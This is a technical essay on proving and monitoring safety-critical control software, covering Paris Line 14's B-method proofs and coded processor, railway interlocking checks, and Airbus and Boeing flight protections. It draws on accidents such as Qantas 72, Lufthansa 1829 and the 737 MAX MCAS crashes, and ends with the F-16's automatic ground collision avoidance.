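The designer has three obligations to prove. The invariant holds at the start if the trains begin in separate sections. It still holds after "enter" because only occ(t) grows, by a section that no other train occupies. It still holds after "leave" because removing a section cannot create an overlap. If the designer forgot to require that s be free, the second obligation could not be proved, because train A could move from section 3 into section 4 while train B was there. Unlike a test, which covers only one sequence of events, the proof covers any number of trains and any order of events.

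The finished program can be simpler than this description. It only needs a table, busy(s), that records whether a section is occupied:

- enter: if busy(s) = FALSE, set busy(s) := TRUE and permit := TRUE; otherwise set permit := FALSE
- leave: set busy(s) := FALSE

A condition called a gluing invariant links the two versions by requiring busy(s) to be TRUE exactly when some train occupies s. It gives three more obligations, one for the start and one for each operation. The obligation for "leave" requires that no second train is in the section when it is marked as free, which the first invariant guarantees.

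The program's "if" is a check made while the trains run, and the proof shows that the check is sufficient. But the invariant is only a safety property, so a program that refused every request would also satisfy all six obligations.

Dolle gives a similar example, in which a train must brake if it overlaps a forbidden zone. The abstract version compares two sets of points. The refined version describes the train as the interval from a to b and the zone as the interval from c to d, and one of its branches leaves the brake off when b ≤ c. But if b = c, the end of the train is on the first point of the zone, so the abstract version requires braking. The branch as printed is therefore wrong, and its proof obligation is false; the condition should be b < c. A test would reveal the mistake only if it included the case b = c.

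### From the model to moving trains

The sets in the example describe the computer's record of where the trains are. The real trains will stay apart only if that record is accurate and each train can stop before the end of its permitted stretch.

*Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) explains how Line 14 handled this. A computer for each part of the line worked out which stretches of track were or might be occupied, and sent every automatic train a target, a point it must not pass. A computer on each train controlled its speed and braking. This is the same stopping-distance check as the cart's, except that it also accounts for gradients. The safety software ran in a fixed 350 ms cycle, during which a train at 40 km/h travels 3.9 m.

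Allowing only one train per section reduces a line's capacity, because a train occupying a few metres of a section keeps others out of all of it. Line 14's engineers therefore divided the physical sections into shorter "virtual blocks". Software inferred which blocks were occupied by combining data from sensors in the physical sections, optical barriers and the trains' position messages. Trains could run closer together, but the engineers had more software to specify and prove. New York's Canarsie line, which Siemens later equipped, has no fixed blocks for its automatic trains. Each train must stay behind a point at the rear of the train ahead, which moves with that train.

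Line 14 was also designed to accept trains with drivers. The system directed these trains through signals, which a driver could override, so avoiding a collision depended on the driver as well as the software.

### 27,800 proofs

Engineers wrote about 115,000 lines of B for Line 14. A tool translated them into 86,000 lines of Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems, and the engineers did not edit the Ada. They used this process only for the safety-critical third of the software, which handled running and stopping trains and opening train and platform doors.

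Atelier B generated 27,800 proof obligations and proved most of them automatically. People had to guide the proofs of the remaining 8.1%, or about 2,250. Abrial puts this work at 7.1 person-months, a figure calculated from an assumed rate of 15 proofs a day, not from time sheets. Two later projects were larger:

| | Line 14 | Roissy airport shuttle | Canarsie line, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 | about 270,000 |
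| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 | over 80,000 |
| Person-months of guided proof | 7.1 | 4.6 | 9 |

The proofs were a small part of the work. For the Canarsie line, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* (Mentré, 2014) lists 28 person-months for turning the requirements into mathematics, then nine each for refinement, proof and functional tests. Half of the listed labour therefore went into stating precisely what the software should do. For the Roissy shuttle, engineers adapted the requirements from an existing shuttle in Chicago. Abrial reports that this caused problems they discovered only while building the model.

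### The record since 1998

Bonvoisin, who headed RATP's reliability and safety division, wrote in 2016 that the Line 14 software had never needed modification since entering service. Dolle, writing for the manufacturer in 2007, reported that no anomaly had appeared in any software developed this way since the line opened.

ClearSy, which sells Atelier B, claims more broadly in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) that nobody found a bug after the proof was complete, even during the tests before opening. Boulanger and Gallardo's account of RATP's own checks complicates this claim. RATP's team ran more than 5,000 tests and reviewed the specifications. It raised 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, spread over three versions in three applications. The supplier corrected all the safety-critical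 anomalies before release.

Both accounts can be true if the anomalies were found before the proofs were finished. But RATP did not rely on the proof alone. The software also passed an independent team's tests, so its clean record in service cannot show how it would have performed with only the proof or only the tests.

### Checking the processor while it runs

A proved program can still go wrong if a bit flips in memory or a compiler mistranslates a line. Line 14 therefore ran its software on the Vital Coded Processor, a technique developed in the 1980s for SACEM. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999), the paper on the project's use of B, presents proof in B and the coded processor as parts of one architecture.

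Each variable X consists of two integers, as Dolle explains. X_F is its ordinary value, and X_C is a check code:

X_C = −(2ᵏ · X_F mod A) + B_X + D

Here A and 2ᵏ are constants of around 10¹⁴, and B_X is a signature for the variable and the calculations that produced it. D changes every cycle so that the processor can detect out-of-date values. Adding 2ᵏ · X_F back to the code cancels the value, modulo A, and leaves only the signature. The signature does not depend on where the trains are, so a separate tool can calculate the correct signature in advance from the source code.

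Suppose A = 97, 2ᵏ = 16 and D = 0, and that X = 5 has signature 20 and Y = 3 has signature 33. Their codes are −80 + 20 = −60 and −48 + 33 = −15. To add the two variables, the program adds their values and their codes separately, and the signature of the sum should be 20 + 33 = 53.

| What happens | Value | Code | Code + 16 × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct addition | 8 | −75 | 53 |
| A memory fault turns 8 into 9 | 9 | −75 | 69 |
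| The program adds X twice | 10 | −120 | 40 |

At the end of each cycle, a fail-safe hardware device compares the signatures with the expected ones. If they differ, it forces every output to its restrictive state, which holds trains back. About one random error in 97 would go unnoticed with A = 97, compared with about one in 10¹⁴ with the real values.

Compiler errors change the signatures too, so the engineers could use an ordinary commercial compiler. This assumes that the compiler and the signature tool don't have matching faults, which Dolle considers reasonable because different teams wrote them.

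The processor cannot detect a design error, because a wrong program that is executed correctly still produces the expected signatures. Line 14 therefore uses a proof before service to guard against design errors and a runtime monitor to detect faults in execution. The monitor stops trains even when a corrupted value would have done no harm. These false interventions are acceptable on a metro, where a stopped train delays people but seldom endangers them.

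### What the proof leaves out

The proof shows that the code matches the formal model. Human review and testing are still needed to check whether the model matches what the railway needs. Siemens wrote its functional tests from the original prose specification rather than the formal version, so that the tests could expose mistakes in the translation.

Because B has no direct way to express real-time requirements, the engineers also assumed that the software runs at constant intervals and relied on the hardware to ensure it.

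The track layout also lies outside the proved code. Line 14's program was generic, and separate data described the line's sections, points and trains. The proof assumed that this data had certain properties, so RATP built a tool to check them, which found many errors. Lecomte and colleagues report that on later metro lines, people took more than six months to check 100,000 items of data against 1,000 rules, while a solver takes minutes once engineers have formalised the rules.

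Main lines have the same problem. In 2019, a high-speed train running under the European Train Control System (ETCS) went through a set of points near La Milesse, in western France, at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 km/h. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) reports that French investigators then recommended making explicit use of testing and formal proof tools when evaluating such data checks. Their project at ClearSy uses a language model to draft the rules. A solver and human reviewers then check each draft, because the model can write plausible rules that are wrong. Of the 147 rules in the specifications Lecomte and Germain studied, 43 concern track data that their tool can examine, and they had formalised 22 of those.

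Correct data can also become wrong on its way to the computer. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) warns that correct logic may act on sensor readings that an attacker has forged or a fault has delayed. Connecting signalling computers to networks for remote maintenance makes this a greater concern than it was in 1998.

The proof tool, Atelier B, can itself accept a faulty proof. An expression such as "the minimum of a set" has no value if the set is empty, and Atelier B does not generate a check for this when a user introduces a new expression during a guided proof. *BARReL* (Bergeron and Trélat, 2026) gives an example in which the tool's interactive prover accepts a contradictory statement. The software described in the paper translates the proof obligations into Lean, a proof assistant that relies on a small trusted core, and requires a proof that every such expression has a value.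 Line 14's engineers used a much older version of Atelier B, and rechecking their 2,250 guided proofs in Lean would show whether any of them depended on an expression that has no value.

### Proving the interlocking of a main line

Ordinary railways are harder to model than Line 14, because they run many kinds of train and their drivers make mistakes. Their basic protection is the interlocking, the logic that lets signals and points change only in safe combinations. Like the miniature example, it prevents two trains from being given the same track.

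In *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (2022), Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues call it "almost hopeless" to prove strictly that trains on such a railway never collide. Drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and pass red signals, for example. Coupling trains is also a normal manoeuvre, but the miniature example's invariant would forbid it because one train must enter a section that another occupies. Their tool, SafeCap, instead checks 55 signalling principles. One is that points may receive a command to move only when the track over them is clear.

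SafeCap treats each principle as an invariant and checks it against every possible change of state. In one project, checking 55 principles against 11,078 state changes meant proving about 609,000 statements, which took 37 seconds on a 16-core computer. An interlocking can have around 2²⁰⁰⁰ states, too many to examine individually.

Over two years, the team checked 26 British interlockings. In six trials, SafeCap found the known errors in minutes, where manual checks would have taken weeks. Its reports also contained false alarms and deliberate exceptions, such as permission to couple trains, so an experienced signalling engineer had to interpret them. SafeCap supplemented the manual checks but did not replace them. Its results are valid only if workers have installed and wired the equipment as the plans show.

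A proof of this kind holds for only one station's layout. *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* (Cimatti, Griggio and Redondi, 2024) describes work with the company that manages Italy's rail network on proofs of the general logic, which would apply to every station that uses it.

### What proof costs

RATP later began proving properties of software that its suppliers had developed by other methods. Bonvoisin says the first use costs about as much as conventional validation, and that replacing tests with proof cut the overall validation workload by roughly 25%. Each time, the proof also revealed unsafe bugs that the suppliers' validation had missed. These figures come from a company that has promoted the method for decades, but finding such bugs is stronger evidence for proof than a clean service record.

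The most complete economic estimate comes from 4SECURail, a European research project. *The 4SECURail case study on rigorous standard interface specifications*, by Belli, Fantechi and colleagues, estimated the effect of using formal methods to specify how two radio control centres hand over a train. Over 15 years, the benefits came to 5.05 times the costs, with a net present value of about €7.1 million. Most of that was the value of passengers' time saved through fewer disruptions. The infrastructure manager that pays for the work would gain about €51,000, and only if suppliers passed their savings on in lower prices.

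The project studied the specification of one interface, not a fully proved controller like Line 14's, and Belli and colleagues warn that they had little data. The estimate still helps explain why railways have been slow to adopt formal methods, since most of the benefit goes to passengers rather than the company that pays.

In the experience of Lecomte and colleagues, companies adopt formal methods only when a customer or a standard requires them, or when they make a task about ten times faster. For Line 14, the customer was RATP. European standards now recommend formal methods more widely. The older railway software standard, EN 50128, highly recommended them only for the two most demanding safety levels, while its successor, EN 50716, highly recommends them for all safety levels.

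## Airliners: flight limits that pilots cannot exceed

Unlike a metro train, an airliner in flight cannot safely stop when a computer develops a fault, so its safety system has to keep working in some form until the aircraft lands. Its pilots may also have information that the computers lack. Airbus nevertheless builds limits into its flight controls that pilots cannot exceed in normal operation. It introduced them on the A320, certified in 1988.

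The A320 is a "fly-by-wire" aircraft. Computers read the position of the pilot's sidestick and send electrical signals to the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces. The rules that convert stick movement into surface movement are called control laws, and the aircraft normally flies in "normal law".

### From stick movement to bounded demand

In an older airliner, pulling back the control column moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose, by a corresponding amount. In ordinary flight, the fore-and-aft position of the A320's stick instead sets a target load factor, which is lift divided by weight. The load factor is 1 g in level flight, and at 2 g everyone on board feels twice as heavy.

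Let s be the stick position, from −1 (fully forward) to 1 (fully back). A simplified version of the rule is:

n = 1 + 1.5s when the stick is back

n = 1 + 2s when the stick is forward

Pulling the stick fully back commands a load factor of 2.5 g, and pushing it fully forward commands −1 g, so no stick position commands 3 g. The computers move the elevators until the measured load factor matches the commanded one.

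The limits in normal law are:

| Quantity | A320 limit |
|---|---|
| Load factor, flaps and slats retracted | −1 g to 2.5 g |
| Load factor, flaps or slats extended | 0 g to 2 g |
| Pitch | 15° nose down to 30° nose up, falling to 25° nose up at low speed |
| Bank | 67°, returning to 33° if the pilot releases the stick |
| Angle of attack | a maximum that depends on weight, flap setting and speed |

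The bank limit roughly matches the load limit. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the wings must produce a load factor of 1/cos φ, which is 2.56 at 67°.

The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing. Above a critical value the airflow separates from the wing, which loses lift and stalls. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the A320's protection against this in an accident report that the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2025), hosts. Once the angle passes a threshold, α-prot, the stick stops demanding a load factor and demands an angle of attack:

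α = α-prot + s(α-max − α-prot)

With the stick fully back, the aircraft settles at α-max, just short of the stall. If the pilot lets go, it returns to α-prot. The NTSB states without qualification that the A320 cannot stall in normal law.

At low speed this limit takes effect before the load limit. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft that stalls at speed v_s in level flight can reach a load factor of at most (v/v_s)² at speed v. It must fly at 1.58 times its stalling speed to reach 2.5 g. At a typical approach speed of 1.23 times its stalling speed, it can reach only 1.5 g.

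The limits on what the pilot can demand are fixed numbers in a program, and no stick movement can override them. The aircraft itself can still exceed them, because the computers set the elevators by comparing the demand with sensor measurements. If a sensor reports an angle of attack of 26° when the real value is 2°, the computers will push the nose down to correct an error that does not exist. A severe gust can also load the wings beyond anything the pilot demanded.

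### Hard limits and soft limits

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, lets pilots exceed its flight limits by pushing harder on the controls. As the plane approaches a limit, motors push back against the controls, so banking past about 35°, for example, takes noticeable force. Engineers call these limits soft and Airbus's hard.

Airbus argues that a hard limit lets pilots use the aircraft's full performance. Few airline pilots have flown at 2.5 g, and without protection they would approach it cautiously for fear of stalling or breaking the aircraft. With protection, a pilot who gets a warning of high ground ahead can pull the stick fully back at once. An aircraft that pulls up from level flight at a load factor of n (in g) gains about ½(n − 1)gt² of height in the first few seconds. After three seconds that is 66 m at 2.5 g, but only 22 m if a cautious pilot pulls just 1.5 g.

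Boeing argues that designers cannot foresee every emergency, so the pilot should have final authority. Supporters cite China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP that fell into a near-vertical dive off San Francisco in 1985 after an engine failed and the crew mishandled the resulting yaw. The crew recovered with about 10,000 ft to spare by pulling an estimated 5.5 g, which damaged the tail. This was more than twice the design limit, and a hard limit would have prevented the crew from pulling that hard.

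How much difference the limit would have made depends on the speed. Pulling out of a vertical dive at constant speed and load factor takes a height of

h = (v²/g) ln(n/(n − 1))

At 250 m/s, this comes to about 1,280 m at 5.5 g and 3,250 m at 2.5 g. The difference of about 2,000 m (6,500 ft) is less than the height the crew had left, but not by a comfortable margin. This difference grows with the square of the speed. Airbus replied that an A320 would have held itself level after the engine failure and never entered the dive.

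The crash of American Airlines Flight 587 in November 2001 supports the case for hard limits. The aircraft, an Airbus A300, lacked this kind of protection, and the pilot's rudder movements overloaded the tail fin until it broke off. A limit on those movements could have prevented the crash. Neither accident settles the argument, because the two policies fail in different emergencies. A soft limit can fail if the pilot doesn't recognise when to stop pushing, and a hard limit can fail if the designers chose the wrong boundary or the computers miscalculate how close the aircraft is to it.

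### Falling back to simpler laws

The limits depend on measurements, so Airbus designs its aircraft to remove them when the measurements become unreliable. Failures of sensors, computers or hydraulics can move the aircraft from normal law to alternate law, which keeps the load-factor limit but may lose the protection against stalling. Further failures lead to direct law, in which the position of the stick sets the position of the control surfaces, with no protections. The Boeing 777's secondary mode also drops the flight-limit protection.

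This is runtime assurance with the pilot as part of the backup controller. Its weakness is that pilots can learn to rely on a hard limit that disappears when the instruments fail, which is also when they have to take over. On Air France Flight 447, an A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to alternate law. The crew then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, which normal law would have prevented, and did not recognise the stall. All 228 people on board died.

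Crews can also force the change by switching off the units that supply the data. So they can lift even Airbus's hard limits in flight, but only through a deliberate procedure on another panel, not by pulling harder on the stick.

### US Airways 1549: the protection during a ditching

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, hit Canada geese after taking off from New York's LaGuardia airport, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain ditched in the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The aircraft's sensors were working, so the accident shows how the protection behaves when its data are correct.

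Soon after the bird strike, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, although the crew never reached that item on their checklist. The NTSB concluded that this kept the aircraft in normal law, a control mode that protects against stalling. The captain could therefore pull the stick fully back just above the water without risking a stall.

The protection also weakened the flare, the final raising of the nose that slows the descent before touchdown. *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a discussion on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, quotes the NTSB's study of the aircraft's performance. In the last seven seconds the nose rose from 9.5° to 11° and then sank back to 9.5°, even though the stick was fully back for the final two seconds and the angle of attack was still below the maximum. According to another extract quoted there, the cause was a damping term in the control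 law that suppresses the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft alternately gains speed as it descends and loses speed as it climbs. The aircraft hit the water descending at 750 ft per minute (3.8 m/s).

The FAA's account of the accident, *Airbus SAS A320-214*, says that the protection "inhibited the flare". This was a false intervention by the definition used for the cart, since the computers restricted a movement that was within the limit. But the aircraft was in that part of the control law only because it was flying slowly. The captain had meant to stay above VLS, the lowest speed that gives a proper margin over the stall. The recorder showed the aircraft at or slightly below VLS for most of the descent and 15 to 19 knots below it in the last 200 ft. The NTSB blamed this low speed for the difficulty in flaring, the high rate of descent and the damage to the fuselage. It noted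 that the angle of attack would never have reached the threshold for the protection at the speed recommended in the checklist.

A loss of speed should have triggered a spoken warning, but repeated ground-proximity alerts suppressed it. Airbus had ranked alerts by priority to avoid overloading pilots with sound.

In its *Aircraft Accident Report*, the NTSB recommended teaching pilots that the protection can change how the nose responds even in normal law. It did not ask Airbus to remove the damping. The remedy is modest, but the case for a stronger one is weak, because without the protection an overloaded pilot pulling fully back at low speed could have stalled the aircraft a few metres above the river.

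### Qantas 72: two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying as Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 ft from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched nose down. The movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the sudden pitch-down to the aircraft's protection against stalling. Its report, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), gives an unusually complete account of how a safeguard can cause an accident.

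The A330 has three units that measure angle of attack and other flight data. Taking the middle of three readings is the usual way to ignore one bad unit, and the aircraft did this for most quantities. For angle of attack it did not, because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. In a sideslip both could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct sensor on the left. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with these precautions:

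- If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle of the three readings, the computers ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If any sensor stayed too far from the middle reading for more than one second, the computers rejected its unit for the rest of the flight.
- After 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted the next pair of readings without comparing them with sensor 3, and then returned to the usual routine.
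- In the usual routine, the value could change only at a limited rate.

This handled a single spike, a sensor stuck at a wrong value and a slow drift. It failed if one spike started the 1.2-second wait and a second spike was present when the wait ended. On Flight 72, unit 1 began sending false values two minutes before the first dive. The ATSB's reconstruction runs as follows:

| Moment | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value the computers used |
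|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held from before |
| 1.2 seconds later, second spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |

The 26° is the average of the two readings. The middle of the three readings would have been about 2.3°, because units 2 and 3 worked normally throughout.

Two functions responded to the false value. Stall protection commanded 4° of nose-down elevator, and a separate correction for a tendency to pitch up at high speed added another 6°. The second spike lasted only about 0.4 seconds after the wait ended, but the rate limit, meant to smooth out sudden errors, kept the false value from falling quickly. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's pull on the stick had no effect.

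The computers' redundancy did not prevent the dives. Each flight control computer has two channels that make the same calculation and compare results. Different teams had written the channels' software, but they had worked from the same specification, so both channels accepted the second spike. Their results differed only because they read the sensors at slightly different moments. This difference was enough to transfer control to another computer, which ran the same algorithm and produced a second, smaller dive less than three minutes later. The aircraft dropped into alternate law only after this second dive.

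#### How the flaw got in

The original design came from the A320 and had no 1.2-second wait. During a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were both briefly wrong, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was correct. Airbus rewrote the algorithm to fix this, and the rewrite introduced the flaw.

The safety assessment listed almost exactly this outcome, a runaway of the protection that would pitch the aircraft down and that the crew could not counteract. But the only cause it identified was two units giving false readings at the same time, which it rated at less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody had seen a unit send repeated spikes, and the unit's manufacturer had not predicted it.

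The ATSB thinks that systematically examining all possible readings in each mode of the algorithm, and especially at the changes between modes, would probably have found the problem. The engineers of Paris Line 14 did something similar when they proved that every operation preserved an invariant. Here the invariant would be that no error in a single unit can move the value by more than a set amount. The algorithm violates it at one step, when the wait ends. The ATSB accepts that such an examination would be hard for a whole flight control system, but considers it more reasonable for a small change to a critical part. Tests would have been very unlikely to find the flaw, because nobody would have chosen two spikes 1.2 seconds apart without already suspecting it.

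This was the only dive of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. That rate, about 3.6 per 100 million hours, was within the range that certification rules allowed for a "hazardous" failure. Airbus removed the wait anyway and added checks that reject a unit whose readings oscillate.

The ATSB considered a worse outcome unlikely because the designers had limited what the protective functions could do. The 10° of elevator movement was close to the most that the functions could command together. The 6° correction worked only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear retracted. Below 500 ft, the stall protection activated only if a high reading lasted two seconds, and the computers would have rejected a faulty unit after one second. In simulations of a dive starting just above 500 ft, the aircraft lost less than 100 ft.

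### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen sensors outvote a good one

Six years later, two units were wrong at the same time on an Airbus A321, a longer version of the A320. The safety assessment had considered this combination too improbable to matter. Germany's accident investigator, the BFU (2015), describes the flight in an interim report. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* identifies it as Lufthansa Flight 1829 from Bilbao to Munich.

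The aircraft took off in rain with 109 people on board. As it climbed into air at −35°C, two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze in place. The computers kept using an angle of about 4.5°, which was normal for that part of the climb, so nothing happened at first.

An aircraft stalls at a smaller angle of attack as it approaches the speed of sound, so α-prot and α-max both fall as the Mach number (the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound) increases. At Mach 0.675, α-prot had fallen to 4.2°, below the frozen reading. The autopilot would have stayed engaged until the reading exceeded α-prot by 1°. But the co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display and disconnected the autopilot, and the protection took over immediately.

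The nose dropped from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it, and the aircraft descended at 4,000 ft per minute while the co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off near 27,000 ft, about 4,000 ft below where the descent began. From then on, someone had to hold the stick more than halfway back to keep the aircraft level.

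The rule for stick demand explains why. With the measured angle frozen at 4.5°, the computers kept lowering the nose until the demanded angle also reached 4.5°. That requires

s = (4.5 − α-prot)/(α-max − α-prot)

At Mach 0.675, where α-max was 5.8°, the formula gives about a fifth of full back stick. It leaves out damping and delays, so it does not reproduce the first seconds of the dive, but it does show how the dive made matters worse. The aircraft gained speed as it descended, which lowered both thresholds further, and at Mach 0.79 level flight took two-thirds of full back stick. If α-max had dropped below 4.5°, no stick position would have kept the aircraft level. Airbus warned operators of that possibility a month later.

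During the dive, the computers also rejected the third unit, the only one giving correct readings, because its readings differed from the other two units' readings. Majority voting works when sensors fail independently. Two sensors that each fail once in 100,000 hours would rarely fail in the same hour by chance, but the same weather can freeze both.

The crew had no procedure for this. They exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground, who eventually suggested that two vanes might have frozen. Almost an hour after the dive, the crew switched off the second air data unit. With the third already rejected, the aircraft switched to alternate law and flew normally. In December 2014, Airbus issued an official interim procedure that told crews to switch off two of the three units to remove the protection. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made it mandatory the next day.

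The switch to alternate law removed a protection that the crew of Air France 447 needed, but it solved the problem on Lufthansa 1829. The computers could not have chosen correctly in both cases by majority vote, because on the Lufthansa flight the majority was wrong.

### MCAS: how much an automatic function may do

The Boeing 737 MAX, which unlike the 777 is not a fly-by-wire aircraft, shows the risk of giving an automatic function authority over the controls. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward. At high angles of attack they produce extra lift ahead of the wing, which makes the control column too easy to pull. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down at high angles of attack by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the large movable surface on the tail.

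The original MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. It could turn the stabiliser by up to 2.5° at a time, which took about nine seconds. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS could act again five seconds after they stopped. Nothing limited the number of movements, so they could add up to more than the pilots could counter by pulling on the column. False readings from a single sensor set off this cycle on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

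The Qantas 72 accident also began with false data from one unit, and the aircraft's computers also briefly did not respond to the pilot's inputs. But the nose-down command ended within two seconds, and the captain then regained control of the elevators. MCAS moves the stabiliser, which stays where MCAS leaves it. The Airbus's designers had limited the protection's authority as well as the pilots', while Boeing set no limit on MCAS's total effect.

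In November 2020 the FAA approved a redesign of MCAS. The software now compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and, with the flaps up, disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5° or more. MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high. It can never turn the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column alone. This last limit matters most because it holds even if both sensors are wrong together, as two were on the Lufthansa flight.

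### JetBlue 1230 and the ELAC recall

On 30 October 2025, an A320 flying as JetBlue Flight 1230 pitched down without a command from its pilots. The autopilot stayed engaged and the aircraft lost a little altitude. Investigators looked at the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), one of the computers that carry out the control laws. On 28 November, EASA issued an emergency directive that barred affected aircraft from carrying passengers until their operators had replaced or modified any L104 version of the ELAC.

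ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* gives the scale of Airbus's request to operators. The American version of the directive, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), covers 2,007 aircraft registered in the United States, of which about 550 might need the change. The FAA put the work at three hours and $255 per aircraft, not counting parts.

In July 2026, EASA replaced the emergency directive with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which keeps the ban on L104. The earlier directive accepted only L103+ as a substitute, while the new one also accepts later versions that Airbus approves. It also requires operators to amend their flight manuals. It describes the danger as an uncommanded elevator movement that could, in the worst case, overload the aircraft's structure. The computer that could cause this overload also enforces the load-factor limit,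 which is meant to prevent it.

The authorities and Airbus have given different parts of the explanation:

| Source | Stated cause |
|---|---|
| EASA's 2026 directive and the FAA's directive | A malfunction of the ELAC is a "possible contributing factor", according to Airbus's preliminary assessment |
| EASA's notice about the 2026 directive | A software update introduced a "susceptibility" in one of the aircraft's computers |
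| Airbus's statement of 28 November 2025 | Intense solar radiation may corrupt data that the flight controls need |

EASA thus attributes the weakness to the software update, and its notice names the JetBlue flight as the event in which the weakness appeared. The radiation explanation comes from Airbus (2025). EASA's 2026 directive, its notice and the FAA's directive do not mention radiation. Both accounts could be true, since an update could weaken a computer's defences against data corrupted by radiation, but the authorities have not said that this happened.

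In the Qantas investigation, the ATSB had already considered whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip in the faulty unit, but it found too little evidence to decide. It did establish that this model of unit was susceptible to such radiation, and that certification rules at the time did not specifically require protection against it. EASA later told the ATSB that it had asked manufacturers to consider the problem on newer aircraft, including the A380 and A350.

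Line 14's coded processor stops the trains when data is corrupted. An airliner has to keep flying, so its system must find a computer that is still correct, which is harder to verify. The system also has to remain correct after every update. The Qantas algorithm and the L104 software both came from changes to a design already in service, and in 2025 the quickest remedy was to return to the previous version.

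## Fighter jets: automatic recovery before hitting the ground

Airbus's computers limit what a pilot can demand throughout a normal flight, whereas the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) intervenes on very few flights. Hitting the ground is a checked state because the system lets the pilot fly low and dive steeply, and takes control only when the aircraft has almost run out of room to pull up.

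The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot does not notice the danger or cannot respond. A hard turn can make a fighter pilot lose consciousness, and a disoriented pilot can dive without realising it. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

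Niedober, Ho and colleagues recount in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that a US defence study in 2005–06 found the rate of these crashes unchanged, although the services had added numerous warning systems. The Pentagon wanted to halve accidents, and the study concluded that fighters could reach that goal only with automatic recovery.

Engineers started working on automatic recovery in 1984. Their first version used a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below but cannot detect a ridge ahead. Versions built between 1990 and 1992 used a digital terrain map instead. According to the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, operational aircraft could not yet store enough data for such a map, and the prospect of saving money by losing fewer aircraft eventually persuaded the Pentagon to adopt the system. The US Air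 Force began using it in 2014.

### From terrain map to pull-up

The system repeats the first four of these steps throughout the flight:

1. It locates the aircraft on the terrain map.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby terrain from the map.
4. It compares the predicted path with the profile.
5. If the path would barely clear the ground, an autopilot rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

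The second step predicts the path the jet would fly during a recovery, not the path the pilot is currently flying. The cart's stopping-distance check similarly tested whether the cart could still stop, rather than whether it was about to hit the wall.

How much height a recovery needs depends strongly on the dive. At constant speed v, with the wings already level, pulling out of a dive at angle θ with load factor n takes a height of

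h = (v²/g) ln((n − cos θ)/(n − 1))

For a vertical dive, this becomes the formula used for China Airlines 006. The table applies it to a fighter pulling 5 g at 200 m/s over flat ground. The last two columns add the height the aircraft loses in the 1.5 seconds before it starts to pull up.

| Dive angle | Height needed to pull out | Height lost in 1.5 s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 4 m | 26 m | 30 m |
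| 30° | 134 m | 150 m | 284 m |
| 60° | 480 m | 260 m | 740 m |

The figure of 1.5 seconds comes from flight tests that began in 1997, when Sweden joined the programme. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The tests showed that pilots accept an automatic recovery if it is aggressive and starts no more than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground. Niedober and colleagues call this interval the nuisance budget.

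The table shows that no single height above the ground can define a nuisance, although earlier designers had tried to use one. A floor of 740 m would suit a 60° dive but interrupt all low flying, while a floor of 30 m would be far too low for a 30° dive.

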